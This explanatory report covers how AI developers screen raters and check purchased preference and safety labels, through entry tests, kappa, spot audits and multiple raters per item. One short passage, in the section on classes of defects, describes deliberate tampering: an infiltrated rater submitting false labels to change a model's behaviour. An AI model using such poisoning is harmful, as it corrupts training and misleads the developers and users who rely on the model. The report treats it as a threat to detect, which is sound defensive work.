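# How AI developers check purchased preference and safety data before training

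## What developers buy and where they can check it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them, called developers, train them first on text and then on human judgments about which answers are better and which are unsafe. Developers buy many of these judgments from vendors, companies such as Scale AI that recruit people to write, compare and label answers. This report calls those people raters, though research papers also use the words labeler, annotator and contractor.

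The trade in preference and safety data is large and mostly private. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the work the company sends to outside platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, including adversarial testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It is much harder to find out how developers check such work before training on it. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert calls the collection of this data the most opaque part of modern training, and points to the HelpSteer datasets from NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also trains models, as the best public examples.

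### Demonstrations, comparisons and safety labels

A demonstration is an answer that a rater writes for the model to imitate. For example, a rater asked to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue might write four plain sentences about sunlight scattering off air. The developer then trains the model to reproduce them.

Preference data records raters' choices between answers. For the same question about the sky, the rater compares a short, correct answer from a model with a longer, livelier one that wrongly says the sky reflects the sea. The rater marks the short one as better, and many buyers also ask how much better it is.

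Safety data consists of labels marking prompts or answers as safe or harmful, and answers written to show safe behaviour. An answer's label can depend on the prompt. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a rater would probably label a warning against mixing bleach with ammonia as safe. The rater would label the same facts harmful if the user had asked how to gas a neighbour's flat.

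Developers usually use comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to score answers as raters would. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this method for OpenAI's InstructGPT. InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2 are the best documented cases of purchased feedback. The reward model gives each answer a score r. It estimates the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any difference in scores to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) across all the comparisons. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that score highly.

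The formula also shows how much a wrong label can affect training. Suppose the reward model already scores the correct answer about the sky 2 points above the mistaken one, which means it predicts an 88% chance that a rater will choose the correct answer. A label that agrees adds a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the scores. A reversed label adds 2.13 and pushes the scores about seven times as hard, toward the mistaken answer. Ouyang and colleagues also had raters rank four to nine answers at a time and trained on every pair in each ranking, so one careless ranking of nine answers could add 36 comparisons to the training set.

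### One delivery, four chances to test it

After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for each task, and everything later depends on these instructions. According to Lambert, outsiders normally never see them. An acceptance test is any check the buyer uses to decide whether raters or their work are good enough, and the buyer can run one at four points.

Developers can make their first check before a rater joins the project. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) used about 200 American raters recruited through Scale AI. Candidates did preliminary assignments, including an assessment of their English, then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. A test like this measures what people can do when they know they are being watched, so it may not show the buyer how well they will work unobserved.

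Checks on work in progress fill some of the gap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. Every rater began with ten training tasks. About 9.4% of the tasks at this stage were attention tests, a type of gold item (an item whose answer the buyer has fixed in advance). For example, a prompt might ask for a school science essay, and the options would be an essay, a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed raters who failed twice. It also held back each group of 500 raters until the group had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of its written justifications as medium or high quality. Meta removed more than 350 people over the whole project.

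The buyer can next check the batch, which is the set of items that the vendor delivers and the buyer judges together. Scale AI delivered the HelpSteer labels, and NVIDIA then ran its own quality assurance and removed annotations that didn't meet its criteria, leaving 37,120 samples. A buyer can also relabel some of the items and compare the results with the vendor's labels, but needs sampling theory to work out how much a clean sample shows about the rest of the batch.

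A developer's last chance to check a batch is to train a model on all or part of it and examine the result. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses this approach to compare annotation methods. The same raters labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and each set was then used to train a reward model. The model's score rose by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and notes on what each task called for, and by 3.2 points under the full protocol, which let them use search engines and strong AI models.

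Testing a model trained on a batch helps developers judge the batch as a whole, but it doesn't identify the bad labels. The judgment is also only as reliable as the test. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test their reward models. This is a sensible way to check whether a model has learned to label as the raters do. But if the raters share a bad habit, the held-out labels will reflect it too, and a reward model that has learned it will score well.

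### The vendor's control and the buyer's test

Scale AI put every HelpSteer annotation through at least two human reviews, plus automated checks, before NVIDIA saw it. That was quality control, the seller's effort to fill the order properly. NVIDIA's later check was an acceptance test. Both may use the same techniques, but in an acceptance test the buyer's reading of the guidelines settles doubtful cases, not the vendor's. A vendor that has misunderstood an instruction will train both its raters and its reviewers on the misunderstanding, so the reviewers won't catch the resulting errors.

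Published accounts seldom show how much the buyer's own test added. For *HelpSteer2*, the successor dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that the vendor and the research team together excluded about half of all annotations, but they do not say who excluded what. At Meta, company auditors and the vendor's managers reviewed the raters' justifications side by side. A long list of checks is also not evidence that the data is good. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveys the quality practices that dataset creators report, but does not analyse how those practices affected the data.

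### What counts as a defect

A defect is a label or answer that the buyer would count as wrong under its own guidelines. This definition is easy to apply to factual labels. If a rater marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, anyone can look up the capital and see that the label is wrong.

Developers cannot look up the correct answer to a preference question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one user who likes a detailed answer and another who finds it too wordy, and neither is mistaken. *Users as Annotators* (2025) states that true labels often do not exist for preference data. Labels are hardest to check when the two answers are similar. The Llama 2 safety reward model matched the raters' choice on 94% of safety comparisons where the rater had called one answer significantly better, but on 55% where the rater had called it negligibly better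 or was unsure. Touvron and colleagues add that raters also agree with each other less on similar pairs. When the rater sees little or no difference, a buyer would struggle to call either choice a defect.

The buyer can settle part of this by choosing between two kinds of annotation. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views. The Llama 2 team took the prescriptive approach to safety and excluded every comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Zhang and colleagues used descriptive annotation, telling raters to ignore what the company might value. With that instruction, no sincere choice can be wrong, which helps explain why Meta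 tested raters' attention and the quality of their written reasons.

Even a sincere answer may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It also points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who consistently uses one of these meanings looks reliable on repeat tests but may be measuring something the buyer did not ask about. The paper acknowledges that many comparisons, especially those with a clear gap in quality, reflect stable preferences.

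### Five classes

When a buyer disputes a label, there are five possible explanations, and having a second rater label the same item would reveal only some of them.

The simplest kind of error is carelessness, when a rater is tired, hurried or misreads the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues report a rater who gave a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt 47 points on one occasion and 1 on another. These errors don't favor any particular direction, so having more raters score each item reduces their effect.

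Systematic error occurs when many raters err in the same direction, such as by favouring long answers or fluent wrong ones. Averaging does not remove it, because five raters who all prefer long answers can all agree on a bad label. A vendor's training may be one source. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) bought from two vendors and found that Scale AI's raters tended to give firm verdicts, while those of Translated, a language company, hedged more. They suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, but Translated's raters also worked on different and perhaps easier prompts, so the cause is uncertain. Errors that look like carelessness can also be systematic. In one safety dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half.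 Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Disagreement is legitimate when two raters read carefully, follow the guidelines and still differ. The HelpSteer2 team kept answers whose helpfulness scores differed by up to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, because such gaps can reflect taste. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the team discarded items with large disagreements, reasoning that either the task was too subjective or the raters had missed something important. A filter on disagreement removes both kinds of item but doesn't show the buyer which problem was present.

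When a rater gives the task to a chatbot and hands in the result, the data has a defect of origin. Meta removed raters it suspected of doing this, and the HelpSteer3-Preference rules allowed web searches but banned language models. The Skywork project let its raters consult strong models and got its best results that way. AI help is therefore a defect only when the buyer has asked for unaided human judgment, in which case even a well-written answer can be defective.

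Deliberate tampering means mislabeling data to change how the model behaves. Outside vendors vetted the people who worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and according to The Next Web, Anthropic has since written that a malicious actor could probably have got one of these jobs before April 2026. Anthropic was worried that such a person could access models running without their biological-weapons filters, but they could also have submitted false labels.

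### Percent agreement and kappa

Developers mostly measure label quality by agreement. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same label. Between two raters it is inter-rater agreement, and between a rater and the developer's own staff it is researcher-rater agreement. Some of it is luck, and kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

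Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each labelled at random but used each label as often as they do now. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table gives two worked examples of 1,000 items each. Both raters choose answer A half the time in the first example and flag 5% of items as unsafe in the second.

| | Choosing A or B | Flagging unsafe items |
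|---|---|---|
| Both choose A, or both flag | 375 | 25 |
| The raters differ | 250 | 50 |
| Both choose B, or neither flags | 375 | 925 |
| Observed agreement | 75% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The safety raters agree on 95% of items but have the lower kappa. Each flagged 50 items as harmful, and the other rater flagged only 25 of those. A rater who marked everything safe without reading it would also agree with either of them on 95% of items, but with a kappa of 0. When harmful items are rare, a buyer can learn almost nothing from percent agreement alone about whether raters can find them.

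For graded scales, the HelpSteer papers use a weighted kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 1. In HelpSteer2, the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings for each item and removed untrusted raters. It rose to 0.791 after the team dropped the items with the widest remaining gaps. Part of that rise comes from deleting disagreements, which raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are right. Neither measure compares ratings with a correct answer, so two raters who always prefer the longer reply will agree on every item and get a kappa of 1.

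## Tests that raters must pass before they label

Developers give candidate raters sample items, compare the answers with those of their own staff, and hire the people who match closely enough. The fullest public accounts of these tests come from OpenAI in 2022 and Meta in 2023. Both accounts are now some years old, and *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found nothing about them in Meta's follow-up work.

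### OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. Users' prompts sometimes touched on controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were good at spotting harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They judged candidates on four criteria:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and answers that the researchers had already labelled. "Sensitive" covered anything that could stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political content.
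- Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and used this question to assemble a team that could cover many groups between them.

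The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The self-assessment had no answer key, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they made the final choice subjectively, though from anonymised data. An outsider therefore can't tell how many of the 40 raters fell below a cutoff.

The cutoff for flagging is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI does not report what share of the test items were sensitive. A candidate who flagged nothing, like the rater in the earlier kappa example who marked everything safe, would pass if sensitive items made up a quarter of the test or less. In the real work, the contractors marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, but OpenAI built its test set for the purpose and probably included a higher share. Even with 40 sensitive items in 100, though, a candidate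 who found only 15 of them and raised no false alarms would reach 75%.

The other criteria give some protection, since the same candidate would also have to rank answers as the researchers did and write tactful replies to difficult prompts. But a buyer that wants raters who can find harmful text should set a separate pass mark for the share of harmful items they find.

The one hint of what the screening changed comes from a second group of raters, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors, did not test, and used only to evaluate the finished model. These raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and agreed with one another at least as often. This is weak evidence against the screening. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, so preferring it probably didn't take much discernment, and the untested group produced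 no training data to compare with the screened raters' data.

### Meta's four tests for Llama 2

Meta's selection process was longer, and its pass marks were firmer.

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on part I to continue, then an average score of 4 on parts II and III |
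| Sensitive topics | 42 questions covering sensitive topics, the ranking of answers and two pieces of answer writing | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| Quality grading | 31 questions that involved grading answers and ranking answers to the same prompt | A match with the team's preferences on more than 26 |
| Answer writing | Responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

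To make the key for the quality-grading test, Touvron and colleagues first collected responses from different members of their team. They marked candidates' written answers by hand. Each test had its own pass mark, so good judgement could not make up for poor grammar, as it might have under a single combined score. The answer-writing test was more lenient than it looks because candidates chose which prompts to answer, and most people would choose the ones they could answer best.

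At least some preference raters probably took these tests, although *Decoding Alignment* takes them to concern the people who wrote demonstrations and says that nobody outside Meta knows whether they applied to preference raters. Meta describes the tests as a way to select people for its "different data collection tasks", and two of the four involve ranking answers, which someone who only wrote demonstrations would have little reason to practise.

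### What 31 questions can tell a buyer

The quality-grading test is the easiest to examine as a measuring instrument, because Meta gives both its length and its pass mark. Let p be the share of all questions of this kind on which a candidate would match the team. This is the candidate's true agreement, and a score on 31 questions is only an estimate of it. "More than 26" means at least 27. If the questions are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing is

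P(pass) = Σ C(31, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(31 − k), summed over k = 27 to 31

where C(31, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 31.

Other projects have used shorter tests. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, raters had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The same formula gives the chance of passing each test:

| True agreement | At least 27 of 31 | At least 16 of 20 |
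|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 24% |
| 80% | 23% | 63% |
| 85% | 49% | 83% |
| 90% | 81% | 96% |
| 95% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Meta's test is very good at keeping out people who guess. Even if every question had only two options, only about 1 guesser in 59,000 would pass. The test is less good at telling a fair rater from a good one. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half with a true agreement of 80% and half with 90%. About 114 of the weaker candidates and 403 of the stronger ones would pass, so 22% of those who pass would be weaker candidates, and 97 stronger candidates would be turned away. If weaker candidates were three times as common as stronger ones, they would make up 46% of those who pass. The real figures would differ somewhat, because questions vary in difficulty and candidates may all have answered the same 31 questions.

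If equal numbers of stronger and weaker raters took the 20-question image test, 40% of those who passed would be weaker raters. The test's answer key may also be hard to match. The project drew its questions from 600 pairs labelled by 20 artists, with what it calls an 80% convergence rate. If that means a typical artist matches the key on 80% of pairs, 37% of artists would fail the test.

A longer test better separates strong candidates from weak ones. With 124 questions and the same proportional pass mark, 108, only 3% of candidates who average 80% accuracy would pass, against 89% of those who average 90%, and the weaker group would make up about 3% of those admitted. But staff would have to agree on answers to four times as many questions, and candidates would have to answer them all. A developer could get much the same information by keeping the entry test short and mixing another 93 gold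 items into each rater's first weeks of work.

Second attempts make a test less selective. For *MENLO* (2025), a dataset of ratings of model answers in 47 languages, raters who scored below 80% on practice tests were retrained. Suppose that candidates who fail Meta's test can take a fresh version after retraining, but learn nothing from the retraining. A candidate whose true agreement is 80% would then have a 41% chance of passing, up from 23% with one attempt. If everyone who failed tried again, the weaker candidates' share of those admitted would rise from 22% to 30%. Retraining presumably does teach people something, but the buyer cannot tell from a pass on the second attempt whether the candidate learned or was lucky.

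### Selecting people who agree with the developer

These calculations all depend on the developer's answers being correct. A pass mark of 27 out of 31 allows four disagreements, so if Meta's team had been wrong on five questions, a candidate who answered every question correctly would have scored 26 and failed. A candidate who shared the team's mistakes could have passed, and later comparisons between raters and the same staff would not reveal those mistakes, because both would make them.

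The answer keys used to test raters can be wrong. Before collecting their data, the *MENLO* researchers rated trial answers in five languages they spoke, judging whether the tone suited local readers. They struggled to agree with one another, and then revised the prompts and guidelines before testing anyone else against their own labels.

Critics object more broadly that, on questions of value, a test of agreement selects people who think like a few researchers at one company. A candidate from a place where people treat a certain political joke as harmless might leave it unflagged. If the researchers flagged it, the candidate loses a mark for knowing something about that place that the researchers may not. Ouyang and colleagues concede much of this, writing that their method aligns the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not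 with any broader notion of human values. Of the 19 raters who answered their survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

The argument for selecting raters who agree with the developer is that it has a policy and needs people who will apply it. Coyne (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. On what he calls the extension model, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves, so the designers have no reason not to overrule a rater they think is wrong. Suppose a developer has decided that its assistant should answer ordinary questions about drug doses. A rater who marks every such answer as unsafe on principle is not applying the developer's policy. On this view, it makes sense to select for agreement, and Coyne regards complaints that the raters are unrepresentative as misplaced.

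The reply holds only as long as the developer claims nothing more for its raters. Coyne says raters might also serve as evidence, about facts or about what a community believes, or have authority, as a representative group entitled to a say in how the system behaves. A developer that wants to know what the public finds offensive defeats its purpose if it removes the people who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds a minor case of this at OpenAI, which screened for agreement with researchers but also asked candidates about their ability to identify sensitive speech for different groups, as though it wanted knowledge that the researchers lacked. He also warns of developers that select raters to agree with them and then present the raters' judgments as independent. The raters then appear responsible for the model's behaviour, although the developer has kept most of the control.

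By Coyne's account, Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement in 2022 and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, banned a small number whose work was very poor, and hoped that diverse data would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked set. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA later listed the resulting dataset among those with low-quality data. They blamed weak models and limited quality controls in general terms, without separating the two, and they were introducing a competing dataset, so their criticism is weak evidence about whether an agreement test would have helped.

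The reply to the objection seems right for safety policy, where the developer must answer for the limits it sets, but it is much weaker for taste and offence. Coyne recommends a different procedure for each kind of judgment. A buyer that followed this advice would test agreement only on questions its guidelines settle. On other questions, it would test whether candidates read carefully, as Zhang and colleagues did with their attention tests.

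### What happens after a rater passes

Even a long test with a perfect answer key measures a candidate's performance only on the day of the test. Suppose a rater agrees with the developer on 90% of comparisons when reading carefully, but after a few weeks starts choosing at random on one comparison in five. With two answers to choose from, overall agreement falls to 82%. The rater is now hardly better than the weaker candidates in the example above, but the entry score on file doesn't reflect the decline.

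The work can also change after the test. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but later told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. A candidate who had learned to match the researchers under one ordering would still have had to learn the other.

At Meta, the comparisons became harder as the model improved. The company collected preferences in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more raters joined. Over that time, raters called the two answers nearly equal much more often. Raters who had shown they could tell a good answer from a bad one now had to choose between two good ones. Developers could retest raters on recent items, using an answer key that follows the current guidelines.

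A rater's judgment may vary from hour to hour. Developers usually assume that one answer has a fixed probability of winning a given comparison, and treat disagreement as noise around it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that some labels shift with the rater's state. This is a hypothesis, and the paper describes what observations would support or weaken it. Available datasets typically contain only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, which is not enough to test it. A buyer that also recorded when each rater worked, and for how long, could at least look for a decline in label quality late in long sessions.

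A pass also does not guarantee that the person who took the test does the work. The vendor for *MENLO* verified each contributor's identity and location during the application, but this does not stop a rater from later lending the account to someone else or handing the task to a chatbot.

### Credentials, interviews and expert raters

Developers now buy many judgments that general raters cannot make. A person without legal training can tell whether a draft contract reads well, but not whether it would hold up in court. For the specialist parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues therefore required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. Over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, about 160 times as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT.

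It is unclear how much the credentials improved the labels. After filtering, inter-rater agreement was the same in the general part of the dataset, which required no credentials, as in the science and code parts, with a weighted kappa of about 0.9 in each. The specialists may have been judging harder material, on which that level of agreement is more difficult to reach. Agreement also doesn't show whether the experts were right more often.

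Many of the detailed accounts of expert vetting from 2025 and 2026 concern people who write and grade test tasks for models, not preference raters. The work is similar enough to make these accounts a useful guide, but they are not direct evidence of how developers select preference raters. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. *Xpertbench* (2026) reports that experts needed at least three years' experience and had to pass an exam in their field, then a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. The trial task is the closest of these checks to the old agreement tests, because it can catch a capable lawyer who would pass a law exam but ignores the guidelines.

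Work by experienced experts still needs checking. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), 256 experts from the vendor Mercor, with an average of 12.9 years' experience, created and reviewed tasks for AI agents. Other experts then carried out 96 of the tasks from scratch, and the team found a minor problem with the prompt, marking scheme or accompanying information in 10% of those 96.

AI systems now conduct some of the interviews. According to Contrary Research, which publishes research for investors, Mercor's system holds structured 20-minute video interviews, and the company had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. If each had sat one interview, the interviews would have taken 156,000 hours, or about 78 years of full-time work for one human interviewer. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The applicant and hiring figures cover different periods, so they can't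 be used to calculate a pass rate.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes the experience of a former content marketer identified as Katya. A Mercor interviewer named Melvin, a faceless male voice, asked her specific questions about her CV. Weeks later she received an offer that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her first project, which involved writing prompts, model answers and marking criteria, stopped after two days. Within days Mercor offered her different work, judging whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone with users. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The introductory video call was scheduled for a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed.

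A schedule like that leaves little time to test someone on the new task. An interview about a marketing career might show that Katya writes well, but not whether she and the client agree on what tone suits a learner in Hanoi. A vendor could test its interviews by checking whether people with high interview scores later do better on gold items.

People still conduct some interviews. hackajob's *EPM Recruiter* (2026), a job advertisement placed with Mercor in August, sought people to hold 20-minute interviews with experts in law, finance, healthcare and engineering whom Mercor had already shortlisted for "a leading AI lab". The interviewers would assess each expert's depth of knowledge and ability to communicate.

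In many of these arrangements, the vendor does the vetting. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) relied entirely on its vendors, which ran skill assessments and interviews, some led by AI and some by recruiters, and reviewed the experts' previous employers and seniority. This saves the buyer a great deal of work but leaves it without an acceptance test of its own at this stage. The buyer has only the vendor's judgment that the experts are qualified, and the vendor has an incentive to approve them because it has an order to fill.

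Tests against the buyer's own labels are still used alongside the interviews. *PLLuM* (2025), a Polish project to build language models, hired external raters through the company KODA.AI, but had NASK, a Polish research institute, prepare the qualification tasks. Only raters whose agreement with expert labels met the project's thresholds went on to live work. For *MENLO*, the vendor certified each rater's fluency and set its own quizzes. The research team added a quiz on the guidelines, then practice tests with an 80% pass mark in each of four categories: fluency, tone, local tone and local facts. The team screened more than 1,000 people in total.

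The practice tests used English examples, although most of the raters would be judging answers in other languages. A Korean rater could pass by understanding what the guidelines meant by local tone, without showing that they could recognise it in Korean. The team therefore set out to hire a separate expert for each language, after a 30-minute interview with a specialist, and to compare the vendor's labels with the expert's once work had begun. It found experts for 43 of the 47 languages.

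## Published checks on labels after delivery

Raters who pass an entry test can still do careless work later, so developers also inspect what vendors deliver. Meta's 2023 account of Llama 2 has one of the fullest descriptions of these checks by a large commercial developer. The company bought demonstrations and comparisons and checked them in different ways. Several makers of open datasets describe their inspections in more detail, filling some of the gaps in Meta's account.

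### Full review

In a full review, someone reads every item and decides whether to use it. Touvron and colleagues describe a team of content managers who went through annotations by hand. A manager could approve an answer only if it met four criteria:

- It was consistent with the earlier conversation.
- It followed the instructions in the prompt.
- It had no mistakes in grammar, spelling or other aspects of writing.
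- It avoided Meta's categories of harmful content, such as text that promoted crime or abuse.

The manager edited and approved answers that needed only small changes, and rejected those that needed major ones, writing feedback on how to improve them.

None of the four criteria requires the answer to be true. Meta told its raters to write truthfully, but an answer that wrongly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 could meet all four. A manager who knew the date would probably have corrected it, but the checklist didn't require anyone to look it up.

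The criteria also suit written answers much better than comparisons. A choice between two answers has no grammar to correct, and a manager would have to check it by reading both answers and choosing again. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. Checking them all at two minutes each would have taken about 47,000 hours, so the content managers probably did not review every one.

Full review is expensive even for written work. In *Human + AI*, Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues (2025) describe the process at their own company, the data vendor Centific. Centific produced more than 40,000 prompts containing invented personal data, for training models to detect such data. It employed one reviewer for every two or three writers, and each reviewer cost more than a writer. A reviewer could accept a prompt, fix it or send it back to the pool for a different writer. Unlike Meta's written feedback,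 reassigning a prompt doesn't by itself teach the first writer anything, so Centific also tracked each writer's common errors and rejection rate.

Meta made a second, much smaller check on its demonstrations after finding that data from different vendors produced noticeably different models. Touvron and colleagues closely examined 180 examples, comparing the raters' answers with those of the model they had trained on such data. The model's answers were often as good as the raters'. Meta stopped buying demonstrations after collecting 27,540 and put more effort into comparisons.

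Comparing the model's answers with the raters' was a sensible way for Meta to decide what to buy next, but a weak test of the data it had already bought. The model had learned from the raters, so if they padded their answers, the model probably did too, and both sets would have looked equally good. If the 180 examples came from the 27,540, they made up 0.7% of the total. Touvron and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 180. They also give no rejection rate for the full review, so outsiders can't tell how much of the vendors' work the content managers threw out.

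### Spot audits

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually clear rule for inspecting a sample. The researchers, at Peking University, built a dataset of answers to provocative questions, using about 70 raters from the labelling company AIJet Data. AIJet's quality team reviewed every item in each finished batch. The researchers then judged at least 10% of the batch themselves and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They could reject a batch only after at least two of them had inspected it. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from a related project, describes the same thresholds and requires two researchers to approve a rejection. Both papers explain that requiring 100% agreement would be unrealistic, would cost the vendor too much and might introduce the researchers' own biases.

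The researchers rejected every batch they inspected in the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for meetings. Agreement at that point was between 60% and 70%, even though AIJet's own team had already reviewed every item. Agreement rose to between 88% and 92% over two months.

Much of the trouble came from the buyer's instructions. At first, raters decided in one pass whether an answer was safe and how it ranked against others. Raters and researchers disagreed about whether a factual mistake made an answer harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. Ji and colleagues then had raters check each answer against 14 specific kinds of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, before ranking the answers. Agreement rose by about 15%. Coyne notes that DeepMind had also asked its raters about specific rules in 2022, such as whether an answer offered financial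 advice. A buyer that had replaced AIJet's raters without changing its instructions would probably have had the same disagreements with the new raters.

The 90% threshold probably describes the safety labels better than the rankings. If two raters each match the researchers on 90% of two-way choices, they must agree with each other on at least 80%. The BeaverTails raters agreed with one another on 82% of safety labels, which is consistent with the threshold, but on only 62% of comparisons for helpfulness and 61% for harmlessness. Unless ties were common, typical raters cannot have matched one set of researchers' choices on 90% of those comparisons. The researchers may have applied the threshold mainly to safety labels. They may also have accepted any ranking that seemed reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet than independently choosing the same order.

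Auditing 10% of a large dataset is still a lot of work. BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels, so the researchers would have made more than 33,000 second judgments on the accepted batches alone. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project to label personal information in which reviewers checked a similar share, 10–15% of production data, because there was so much data and review was slow and costly.

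This kind of audit also leaves most individual errors in place. Suppose a batch of 1,000 labels has 100 that the researchers would dispute. A 10% sample would include about 10 of them, and the batch could pass. Even if the researchers corrected those 10, the other 90 or so would go into training.

The inspection for *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, was lighter. Its prompts test models rather than train them, but MLCommons bought them in much the same way. It invited proposals from six organisations, scored the proposals and hired three of the organisations to write prompts that might draw out hazardous answers. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism across four languages, a total of at most 750, equivalent to about 3% of the 24,000 in the English sets alone. MLCommons also analysed the prompts' diversity and coverage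 of hazards. It concluded that all three suppliers "generally satisfied these quality checks", but it gives no pass mark, so it is hard to know what would have counted as failure.

The suppliers' Hindi prompts still had known weaknesses. MLCommons says the suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. It commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 new prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes, working with social workers, psychologists and journalists. This suggests that a general realism check can pass work that local specialists would want to redo.

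### Several raters for each item

Buyers can also pay several people to label the same item and compare the results. The first HelpSteer dataset had one rater per answer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started with three raters per answer and added two more when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. They then kept the three ratings that agreed most. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two.

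This more than triples the labelling, and the team and Scale AI together excluded about half of the ratings. The team kept 3 of every 3.41 ratings and then dropped 10% of items, which would remove about 21% of ratings. Some of the other exclusions presumably came from raters whom Scale AI removed as "untrusted" or because they consistently disagreed with others. Removing raters who disagree gets rid of people who guess, but it would also remove a careful rater whose colleagues all made the same mistake.

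For the same prompts, the team also collected direct comparisons on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw choices. The team then kept the three closest verdicts on each pair and dropped the pair if those three were still more than 2 points apart. For example, verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would leave −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the team would drop the pair. This filtering raised kappa to 0.843, and also removing pairs whose average verdict rounded to zero (22% of the samples) raised it to 0.878.

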